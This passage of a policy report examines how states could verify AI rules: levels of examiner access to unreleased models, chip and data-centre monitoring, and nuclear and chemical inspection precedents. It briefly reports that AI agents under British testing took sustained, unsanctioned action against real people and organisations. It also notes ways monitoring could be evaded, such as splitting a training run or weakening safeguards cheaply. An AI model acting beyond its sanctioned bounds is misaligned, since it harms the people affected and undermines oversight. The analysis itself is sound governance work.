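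| Queries with safeguards removed | What it can do when it does not refuse and no filter blocks the answer | Medium | Medium |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | What it can do after further training on the examiner's own data | Medium | Medium |
| Sight of internal activity | The signals inside the model as it works, which may reveal parts of its design | High | Medium |
| Weights examined on the developer's premises | The complete model, but only during the visit | High | Medium |
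| Weights copied abroad | The complete model, to keep and run | High | High |

The scores don't capture some differences between levels. A dishonest examiner could more easily use a model to help plan a cyberattack if its safeguards were removed. Fine-tuning is hard to classify. Charnock and colleagues count it as white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues count it as grey-box, the intermediate level. Grey-box seems reasonable if the developer runs the extra training itself and never shows the examiner the weights.

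Even partial access to a model's internal workings can reveal trade secrets. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out details such as the model's size. Nevertheless, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the EU's voluntary code of practice lists access to a model's internal activity and to versions with the fewest safeguards as examples of adequate access for independent evaluators. Developers that sign the code have therefore accepted in principle that some outsiders may need to do more than send a model queries.

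### What examiners miss with less access

Examiners who have to wait for the public release miss the most. Filters may block their dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect a good filter rather than a harmless model. Query limits can leave them with too few results to draw statistical conclusions. People may already be misusing the model by the time the tests are finished.

Early access to a version without safeguards solves much of this. If examiners can also read the model's reasoning, they can better tell whether it refused a task or was unable to do it. But they can try only a limited number of prompts and may miss one that would reveal a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which testers who could see the model's internal activity got more robust results than those who relied on queries. Hurel and colleagues add that without information about a model's design,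 examiners may misjudge what caused an answer.

These arguments show that deeper access helps, but not by how much, because neither paper measures how many dangerous abilities examiners miss at each level. Charnock and colleagues relied on earlier literature and discussions with experts. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, based their risk ratings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from AI companies. They also left out testing by government regulators, whose security and motives may differ from a private evaluator's.

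Some improvements to testing would not require deeper access. The British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute has also found that AI agents can do more when testers let them use more computing power, so too little can make a model look weaker than it is. Another two weeks and more computing power might therefore reveal more than a brief look at the weights, and would expose much less.

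### Why copied weights are different

At the first five levels, the model stays on machines that the developer controls, which is why Washington could cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models at short notice in June. If a British institute had held a copy of the weights, an American order could have stopped Anthropic from sending updates, but it could not have switched off the copy. If Britain had promised to delete the copy, no one could have verified that it had done so.

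A copy of the weights also gives its holder the capabilities that the examiners were supposed to measure. The holder can run the model on its own chips, train it to ignore its safeguards and use it for espionage or cyberattacks without the developer seeing any queries. A state that hosts a frontier developer therefore gives up much more by sharing the weights than by letting an ally test the model.

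Every copy of the weights also has to be kept safe. The British institute is one of the most experienced testers, yet in 2026 it disclosed that agents it was testing had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One of the models involved was Mythos 5. A developer can cut off a hosted model in such a case, but only the institute could shut down a copy running on its own machines. A second copy would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

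A copied model may not be a permanent loss, because open models catch up quickly. The institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a copy would give its holder a large advantage for perhaps half a year, after which anyone could download a similar model. But pre-release testing takes place at the start of that period, when a copy is most valuable.

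No foreign government or international body is publicly known to have held the weights of a closed frontier model. AI safety institutes have used the weights of open models in their joint exercises, but anyone can download those. Britain says little about its testing, so a secret arrangement is possible, but it seems unlikely because even the right to send queries was in doubt for several weeks.

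### Ways to lower the cost

Developers can let outsiders study a model's internal workings without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe "structured access", in which an examiner sends an instruction through a controlled connection, and the developer's computers run the analysis and return only the result. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, could also keep the examiner's questions secret from the developer, which matters when a test about biological weapons itself contains dangerous information. For now, such tools are too slow for routine use on the largest models, and enclaves still need all the parties to be online at once.

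Examiners could also visit the developer and work in a secure room, on accounts that expire automatically, with an escort and a record of every file they open. Other industries already use such measures, and inspectors of secret nuclear sites accept comparable limits. The weights would stay where they are, but the examiners would be using the developer's machines, so they would need some way to check that the model they were examining was the one the developer planned to release.

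In a joint team, officials from both countries would test the model and see the results at the same time. The British and American institutes have worked together this way before, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open model. To test an unreleased American model, a joint team would still need permission from the developer, and probably from the US government, but the American side would learn immediately of any weakness the British testers found.

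The host gives up the least control if it runs the tests itself and lets foreign observers watch. The observers would learn how the host tested the model and what it found, but they could follow up a suspicious answer only if the host agreed. They would also have little protection against a host that chose easy tests, though they could reduce this problem by bringing some of their own tasks and revealing them only on the day of the test.

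Most of these methods protect the weights, but the US government's stated worry in September was about what the models could do to American systems. A secure room would not address that worry, because an examiner could still leave knowing that a certain kind of network is vulnerable. A fixed head start for American reviewers, perhaps two weeks, followed by guaranteed British access before release, would address it more directly. The United States would then have a duty to share models with Britain, an obligation it has so far avoided.

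## Monitoring of chips and data centres

Testers can examine only the models they know about. To find out whether a company or a rival state is training one in secret, a government has to monitor the chips used for training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into confirming that declared work is what its owner says it is and ruling out undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

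Chips are much easier to count than software, because each one has to be made in a factory and then housed, powered and cooled in a data centre, while anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen factories could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023, and that companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States dominated the most advanced production. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI-cluster performance and China about 15%. Monitoring would therefore expose these two countries far more than any others.

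### Five methods of monitoring

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms as deployable now, available in the near term, in need of research, or speculative. Of the five main ways to monitor compute, the one that reveals the most is the least ready to deploy.

Satellite images and power data can show that a large data centre exists and roughly how much electricity it uses. Infrared cameras can find an undeclared site by its heat. A state gives up almost no sovereignty by accepting this monitoring, because foreigners can collect much of the data without its permission. These methods work today, but only for coarse detection. A climate simulation also draws a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often such work is mistaken for AI training on the basis of power readings. Scher and Thiergart add that estimates are difficult at a site that mixes old and new chips, because older chips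 use more electricity for the same work.

In a declaration, a government or company lists its chips and where they are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests giving every state-of-the-art chip a unique number, entering it in a registry and later auditing a random sample. Monitors could use the registry to see how much computing power a country has and who owns it, which is sensitive if some of the chips belong to the armed forces. Ansari expects governments could build a registry in the near term. But a registry would miss undeclared chips, and unlike nuclear material, chips give off no radiation that border guards could detect. Gomes notes that one network used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Monitors would have to compare the registry with factory and customs records, and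 probably send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart also propose joint monitoring of data-centre entrances to detect chips entering or leaving, and think it could be ready in less than two years.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Their reports could establish when a large job started and who paid for it. They would also reveal customers' plans, since a sudden order for 50,000 chips suggests a training run. States could use this method now. A US executive order of 2023 required reports on large clusters and on foreign customers who trained large models, until the government revoked it in January 2025. However, cloud providers' reports would not cover developers that use their own data centres, and a customer can split a job between several providers. According to one analysis that Ansari cites, the training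 of BLOOM, an open language model, could have been disguised as 58 separate jobs.

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. A chip smuggled from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur, however good its connection. The smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer without a device near the server that answered in its place. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates software versions of these checks as near-term.

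Nvidia, the American designer of many leading AI chips, already uses a version of this check. Its Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The chip signs its data with a digital certificate that Nvidia installs during manufacture, and American inspectors can compare the estimated location with the site named in the export licence, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as a single large training run might use. It was optional at first, but at the end of November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it for US Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen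 Huang faces lawmakers*.

The most revealing method records what the chips computed. In an influential early proposal that Yonadav Shavit made in 2023, as Ansari describes it, software built into each chip would regularly save a snapshot of the weights during training and calculate a short digital fingerprint of it, which the developer could not later change unnoticed. Inspectors would check whether the logs from a sample of chips matched the developer's account of the training. If a tenth of the chips at a site had taken part in a forbidden run, and the log of each one revealed it, a random sample of 44 chips would give inspectors a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only one chip in a hundred had taken part, they would need to sample about 460 for the same chance.

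To check such a log thoroughly, someone has to repeat parts of the training with the developer's own data and weights. Shavit suggested doing this on a neutral cluster of chips that both sides trusted, but left the design of secure and efficient checks to future work. In 2026, Ansari still rated these checks as needing research.

### Estimating the size of a training run

A monitor can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying four numbers: how many chips took part, how many operations each can do per second, how much of that speed they achieved, and how long they ran. The third number, utilisation, is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation, for 90 days:

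100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

A training run on this cluster would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations in about three days and California's threshold of 10^26 in 29 days. A monitor who received readings only once a quarter might not learn of the run until it was over.

The table shows how the estimate improves as the host discloses more. The ranges are illustrative and assume that an outside observer could narrow the possibilities to 80,000–120,000 chips, a speed of 0.5–2 × 10^15 operations a second, 20–50% utilisation and 60–120 days.

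| What the monitor has | What the host must disclose | Estimated size of the run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power data only | Almost nothing | 4 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Also a declaration of chips | Their number and type | 1.0 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26 |
| Also a cloud provider's records | When the job ran, and for which customer | 1.6 × 10^26 to 3.9 × 10^26 |
| Also counters inside the chips | How hard the chips worked | 3.1 × 10^26 |

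With satellite and power data alone, the highest estimate of a training run's compute is 30 times the lowest, and the monitor cannot tell whether the run passed California's threshold. If the monitor also has a declaration and believes it, the highest estimate is five times the lowest. Location checks don't directly narrow the range, but they make it harder to declare chips at one site and use them at another.

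The last step is the hardest to secure. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak against a determined cheat because Nvidia built them to find faults and their readings are open to the chip's control software. Besides location, Fleet Intelligence collects data on power use, utilisation, memory traffic and the performance of connections between chips, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. A government that accepts the tool as a location check could therefore also reveal how heavily its companies use their chips.

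### Telling training from everyday use

Even an exact count of operations doesn't show what they were for. The 3.1 × 10^26 operations might have trained one new model or answered billions of customers' questions with an existing one (inference). Anyone enforcing a treaty that restricted training would have to distinguish training from inference, because few governments would agree to shut down services that their citizens already use.

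Training and inference can look different from outside. In a conventional training run, all the chips constantly exchange updates, so power use and network traffic stay high throughout. In inference, smaller groups of chips answer separate requests. Ansari cites software that used power, network and chip readings to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in that study cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator who disguises training.

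Changes in how developers train models are also making the difference between training and inference smaller. When developers refine a model by rewarding its better answers, the model first has to produce answers, which is the same work as inference. Some developers have also trained models on chips that communicate only occasionally. In the INTELLECT-1 project, the chips exchanged updates once every 38 minutes.

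*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes to limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that they can run existing models but cannot efficiently train large new ones. Monitors would then need to check the connections but not the content of the work. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual connection speed, so the limit would have to be very strict. This might also slow the largest models in everyday use, because they run on several chips at once. If the host refused the limit, monitors would have to look more closely at the work itself.

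### China and the H20 chip

China's treatment of an American chip, Nvidia's H20, in 2025 is the clearest evidence of how a major power reacts to suspected foreign monitoring inside its hardware. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April and allowed it again in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to submit documents and explain "backdoor safety risks", meaning hidden ways into the chip. The Associated Press, in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), and China's state news agency, in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (Xinhua, 2025), both reported this.

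The regulator, citing unnamed American AI experts, claimed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely. It also mentioned US lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It said it was acting to protect Chinese users' data under three national laws, according to TRT World (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone remote access or control, and argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that they should not.

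Chinese authorities also told companies to avoid the H20, most strongly for government or national security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). So Beijing was willing to discourage purchases of a useful chip because of a function that its maker said did not exist. It may also have wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, since it has invested heavily in domestic chips to reduce the country's dependence on foreign ones.

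The dispute is only indirect evidence about monitoring that states agree to. China objected to a function that a rival might control alone, without China's consent and with no equivalent Chinese access to American chips. China might respond differently to a treaty that applied the same checks to both countries, but it would still want proof that the hardware did nothing beyond those checks.

Companies in smaller countries have less choice. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly have to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners and get preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. These providers may accept foreign monitoring because they need the chips, and their governments may not have been asked.

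### American law on chip location

The proposal the Chinese regulator mentioned was probably the Chip Security Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster had introduced that May. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

A press release from another House committee, relayed in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, describes the bill as requiring location verification, but the March text is more flexible. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The mechanism could be a signal from the chip or a periodic audit at the customer's site.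 ZDNet Korea reports that the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the Commerce Secretary could waive some rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

Companies have given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's later claim that Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could track its chips. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account, but the software it now requires some customers to use suggests that basic location checks are feasible.

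The Chip Security Act was not yet law in mid-November 2026, but its supporters hoped to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had passed only in committee. The Senate version included the Act, The Korea Times reported on 11 November (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, which Rehman expected in December.

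The bill is meant to stop smuggling, and location data alone would not show whether a buyer was training a dangerous model. The bill would take no sovereignty from the United States, because the US government would be monitoring chips in other countries. It could make monitoring harder in the long run if buyers switch to Chinese chips to avoid American tracking.

### How ready the technology is

Baker and colleagues found six largely separate ways to verify compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. One uses security features inside the chips, two attach devices to the outside, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

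The outside devices would either intercept the data that chips exchange or measure a physical quantity such as power. With power meters, monitors could estimate how much work a site had done and compare it with the jobs its owner declared. They would then repeat parts of those jobs on trusted machines to check the declarations. If a site had done 3.1 × 10^26 operations and the declared jobs accounted for only 2 × 10^26, the remaining 1.1 × 10^26 could include a training run above California's threshold.

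Baker and colleagues conclude that the approaches based on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, although a state with a few loyal accomplices might defeat them. A cheating state could probably get around both the chip features and the outside devices until researchers make substantial progress. Their working paper draws on earlier literature and 18 expert interviews, and they point out that many of the technologies do not exist yet or lack serious testing.

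Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about the hardware. Cloud records work well when a government regulates its own companies but are of little use for a treaty, because a rival state has no reason to trust them. Counters and training records inside the chips would suit a treaty much better, but they could take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy widely. Ansari's pessimistic estimate is that by about 2032, new chip factories and new ways of distributing training could make it much harder to impose such hardware on everyone. These ratings are Ansari's judgement of published work, and a chip company or an intelligence agency may have made more progress in secret.

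### Whether private hardware removes the cost

Some chip designs are meant to let a state prove that it is following a rule without revealing its work. A protected part of the chip would run an agreed check and sign the result with a secret key. Outsiders could learn, for example, that a training run had stayed below 10^26 operations without seeing the data, code or weights. Gomes proposes such hardware, supervised by an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as an alternative to restricting open models.

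If the hardware worked, it would greatly reduce exposure and could make monitoring acceptable to a government worried mainly about theft of its companies' secrets. But according to Ansari, the H100's protected computing does not yet work across the many chips that a frontier training run needs. Ansari expects later products to support this.

The state would still have to trust whoever designed and made the chip. A government could not secretly alter thousands of chips one by one, but Ansari warns that it could insert a backdoor into an entire production run at the design stage or in the factory. China's complaint about the H20 reflected this kind of fear, and a promise of privacy from the same manufacturer would not have removed that fear. Devices attached to the outside of the chips might help, because engineers from both countries could examine them before installation.

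Someone would also have to decide what the chips must report and who could change the rules. The leading design for this kind of hardware, FlexHEG, can destroy its secret keys or permanently disable the chip if anyone tampers with it. It could also be made to stop working when an official licence expires. A state with such chips might therefore lose control of its data centres even if it kept all its secrets. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any monitoring tool that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

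Privacy-preserving hardware can lower one part of the sovereignty cost but cannot remove the rest. Ansari reports that even FlexHEG's designers thought fully automatic checks inside chips were unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would consider them a violation of sovereignty.

### Who does the monitoring

A government that monitors data centres on its own territory gives up no sovereignty and gains control over its companies. It could also share a summary with other states, but they would have to take it on trust. Even domestic monitoring has been limited. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures, without an independent technical way to check them.

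The table compares two kinds of foreign monitoring. In both, the monitors learn where the chips are and how heavily their owners use them, but not what the chips compute. As before, the table leaves out precision.

| Dimension | A rival, through the chips it sells | An international body, under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low: the buyer accepts a condition of sale | High: the state must declare its chips and provide records |
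| Delegation | Low: no third party has a role | Medium: the body checks compliance, but cannot stop a run |
| Exposure | Medium: the rival learns how much computing power the state has and uses | Medium: the body's staff learn the same |
| Reversibility | Medium: the buyer can remove the software, but the rival keeps the data | Medium: the state can leave, but the body keeps the data |
| Final decision | Low, if the chips only report | Low: the state still decides what its companies may train |

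By these scores, monitoring by an international body costs more sovereignty than monitoring by a rival, but it is hard to imagine China preferring the rival. The scores measure how much foreigners see but don't account for who those foreigners are. A rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets or tighten its export controls, while an international body could at least promise to keep the list confidential and apply the same rules to everyone. A rival that made the chips might also be able to turn them off, which would raise the score for the final decision to high.

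International monitoring of chips and data centres scores the same on each dimension as a treaty that lets an outside body demand information about AI incidents, and it requires states to give up more sovereignty than voluntary testing of unreleased models. If the body also received records of what the chips computed, exposure would rise to high, and states would give up more sovereignty than under the incident treaty. States might therefore accept declarations and power readings well before records from inside the chips. Declarations and power readings alone could reveal a very large undeclared data centre, but they would often miss a forbidden training run inside a declared one.

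## On-site inspection of nuclear and chemical facilities

Inspectors would probably have to enter a declared data centre to find a forbidden training run there. No state is known to have let international inspectors into a frontier AI laboratory or the data centres it uses. Most states have accepted inspectors in nuclear and chemical plants, under rules that limit where they can go and what they can see. Governments also tried to agree on visits to biological facilities, but the United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001.

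### What nuclear inspectors may do

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (INFCIRC/153), covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The state declares its uranium and plutonium, records every change in its stocks and reports to the agency. Inspectors compare the reports with the records, measure the material, and can use seals and surveillance to detect tampering between visits.

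The IAEA document *The Structure and Content of Agreements* limits routine inspections to "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed in advance. The agency gives 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere, though it may make some random visits unannounced. A state can reject a proposed inspector and escort those it accepts. It can also ask that inspectors measure what enters and leaves a commercially sensitive process without studying the process itself.

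If the agency finds a state's explanations inadequate, it can seek a special inspection at other places. The agency needs the state's agreement, but its board can call on the state to act if the matter is urgent.

The agreement even caps inspection time. A reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days a year. For plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, the annual cap is 30 × √E inspector-days, but never lower than 450, where E is the amount of material in "effective kilograms". One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, as do ten tonnes of natural uranium. A plant that handles 900 kilograms of plutonium a year could receive up to 30 × √900 = 900 inspector-days.

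These rules work well for declared material but poorly for material that a state hides. In 1997, after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540. States that accept it must declare much more, including research that uses no nuclear material (Congressional Research Service, 2017). The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* also lists uranium mines, nuclear waste, factories that make sensitive equipment, and every building on a nuclear site.

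The Protocol also allows visits at short notice. Inspectors at a declared nuclear site may ask to see another part of it with as little as two hours' notice, and the agency can give 24 hours' notice of a visit to a location the state never declared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. At undeclared locations, inspectors mainly take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a surface, which can contain traces of nuclear work long after the material has gone.

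On 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of those 144, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements. Guinea and Somalia brought both instruments into force in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). This would raise the totals to 193 and 146 if nothing else changed.

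Even with this much access, the agency needs time to become confident that a state is complying. By June 2026 it had concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful use, and it was still evaluating another 63 states that had both instruments.

A state can also stop cooperating. After attacks on its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). The agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. Iran was still bound by its safeguards agreement, but inspectors could not force their way in.

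### Chemical plants and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapon and applies the same rules to every member. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, monitors the destruction of old stocks and routinely inspects commercial plants. The convention sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists. The second list covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and plants that make or use more than a set amount of one get at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection lasting up to 96 hours. The third covers chemicals that industry produces in large quantities, and plants that make them get five days' notice of an inspection lasting up to 24 hours.

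A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection at any location, declared or not. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border and cannot veto the visit. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request.

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The threat of one may have deterred some cheating, but states may also have held back for fear of retaliation or the embarrassment of a search that finds nothing. Members have legally agreed to let inspectors go anywhere, but nobody knows whether a major power would let them in.

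Negotiators made this right acceptable partly through managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit some rooms to a single inspector. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means. The host can also take up to 108 hours after the team reaches the border to admit inspectors to the disputed site, which gives it time to prepare.

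The nuclear Additional Protocol contains a similar right. *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, lists managed access on request and protection of confidential information among the IAEA's duties.

### The conditions that Congress attached

The United States accepted both systems but reserved the right to keep inspectors away from some places. Its 1998 law implementing the chemical convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. In 1997, the Senate had required that samples collected in the United States never go to a foreign laboratory. That restriction makes it harder for other members to trust the results, because the convention relies on analysis by more than one approved laboratory to settle disputes.

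As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States did not have to accept the Additional Protocol. Its version has a national security exemption that the British and French versions lack, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation (NTI, 2021). It also differs from the model protocol in purpose, since the agency is supposed to use visits to American sites to develop better methods for finding secret programmes in countries without nuclear weapons.

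Congress added further restrictions in December 2006. Before inspectors can take environmental samples at a specific American location, the president must report to Congress that the sampling is necessary and will not expose anything "of direct national security significance", according to the U.S. Code's *Application of national security exclusion to location-specific environmental sampling*. The Code sets similar conditions for sampling over a wide area. Another section requires the US government to give a site's owner or operator written notice before inspectors can visit.

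Even this limited acceptance had diplomatic value. The United States wanted to show that it was not asking other countries to accept a commercial disadvantage it would avoid itself. A Senate committee later called the American signature a significant factor in many non-nuclear-weapon states' early decisions to accept the Protocol. Token inspection of the strongest state can therefore help persuade weaker states to accept inspection, even if it reveals very little.

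### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes to the text would not fix it.

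The American government argued that the protocol would endanger its biodefence work and the commercial secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies. It also thought the inspections would not catch cheats. A cheating state can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample, using the same fermenters that make vaccines, and clean the equipment before inspectors arrive. Supporters thought declarations and visits would at least make cheating riskier, but the talks collapsed without American support.

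A government may accept inspections that reveal a lot of sensitive information if it expects them to catch its rivals cheating. The United States refused inspections because it expected to reveal a lot and learn little. Data centres could pose the same problem, because inspectors might see valuable trade secrets and still miss a prohibited training run.

### Why states said yes

Four conditions help to explain why the nuclear and chemical systems won acceptance and the biological protocol did not.

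| Condition | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical convention | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Yes: uranium and plutonium | Mostly: listed chemicals and declared plants | No: a tiny sample can become a stockpile |
| Limited military value to the inspected state | Yes for most members, which had renounced nuclear weapons | Yes: members had agreed to give up chemical weapons | Partly: the weapons were already illegal, but biodefence was not |
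| Exemptions for the strongest | Yes: nuclear powers choose what to open | None in the treaty, but US law added one | None broad enough for Washington |
| Benefits in return | Nuclear technology and training | Trade in listed chemicals with other members | Technical cooperation, mostly of interest to poorer states |

Nuclear inspection came with benefits for states from the start. The statute reproduced in IAEA (2026) directs the agency to help members obtain materials, services, equipment and training, with particular attention to poorer regions. Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it restricts trade with countries that have not joined.

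Three cases are too few to prove that any one condition is necessary. The chemical convention succeeded without formal exemptions for great powers, perhaps because they had already decided they could do without the weapons. But a proposal for AI inspection that met none of the four conditions would have no obvious precedent.

### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that the first condition holds unusually well for frontier AI. International rules could focus on the world's five to ten biggest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of equipment controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters.

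The proposed International AI Agency would start by testing models and developing safeguards with the network of AI safety institutes. It would try out inspections of data centres only in its fifth phase. As an incentive, the proposal suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its domestic regulation.

Inspecting data centres might not require many inspectors. The nuclear limit for a reactor is 50 working days of inspection a year. Spending that long at each of 100 large data centres would take 5,000 days, or about 17 inspector-years at the nuclear agreement's rate of 300 days per inspector-year. Recruiting people who understand the chips and software would probably be harder than paying them.

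Accascina sees the IAEA's history as a hopeful precedent. He concedes that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in opening its laboratories, but points out that nuclear safeguards looked just as unlikely in 1953 because of the rivalry between Washington and Moscow. The agency was founded four years later. He thinks both sides had concluded that it was better to be able to see what the other was doing.

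The history of nuclear inspection offers only limited encouragement for AI oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not inspect the superpowers' weapons laboratories. Comprehensive safeguards became mandatory only after 1970, and only for states without nuclear weapons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent because American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, but they were counting missiles that both governments had agreed to destroy.

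### How far the conditions hold for AI

Chips meet the first condition because inspectors could count processors in a building much as they count fuel rods. Models don't, because a copied model can run elsewhere without any record at the original site. Gomes, who favours a body similar to the IAEA, stresses how many models have already spread beyond large data centres. By 2025 the platform Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. In one experiment that Gomes cites, researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20, a job too small for a data-centre inspector to notice.

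AI also has no equivalent of the effective kilogram, which puts different nuclear materials on one rough scale of usefulness for weapons. FLOP measures the size of a training run, which only loosely indicates how dangerous the resulting model will be. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges that the institutions it proposes would make much less sense if more computing power stopped producing better models or if developers could spread training widely, as some already do.

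The second condition, limited military value, is probably the hardest for AI to meet. The United States and China have not renounced powerful AI the way most states have renounced nuclear weapons. They want it for intelligence, cyber operations and economic growth, and the same chips can serve both hospitals and armies. Exempting military data centres would protect the most sensitive work but would also give each government an obvious place to hide a forbidden training run. Nuclear safeguards have a smaller version of this problem with submarine reactors, for which the IAEA has to negotiate special arrangements.

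An exemption for the strongest states would defeat the purpose of inspecting frontier AI. Nuclear safeguards could exempt the five recognised nuclear powers and still prevent other countries from building bombs. But an AI agency that could inspect every country except the United States and China would mostly visit countries with no frontier AI to declare. A narrower exemption could work if it covered only a few rooms or records and left inspectors enough access to check the rest.

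A reliable supply of chips is a strong incentive for countries that import them. A state in Africa or Southeast Asia might readily accept inspectors in exchange for one. The offer means little to the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and China has already discouraged purchases of the H20, an American chip it does not trust. For these two countries, the main benefit would have to be assurance about each other's conduct, which depends on whether the inspections work.

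### What inspectors could do in a data centre

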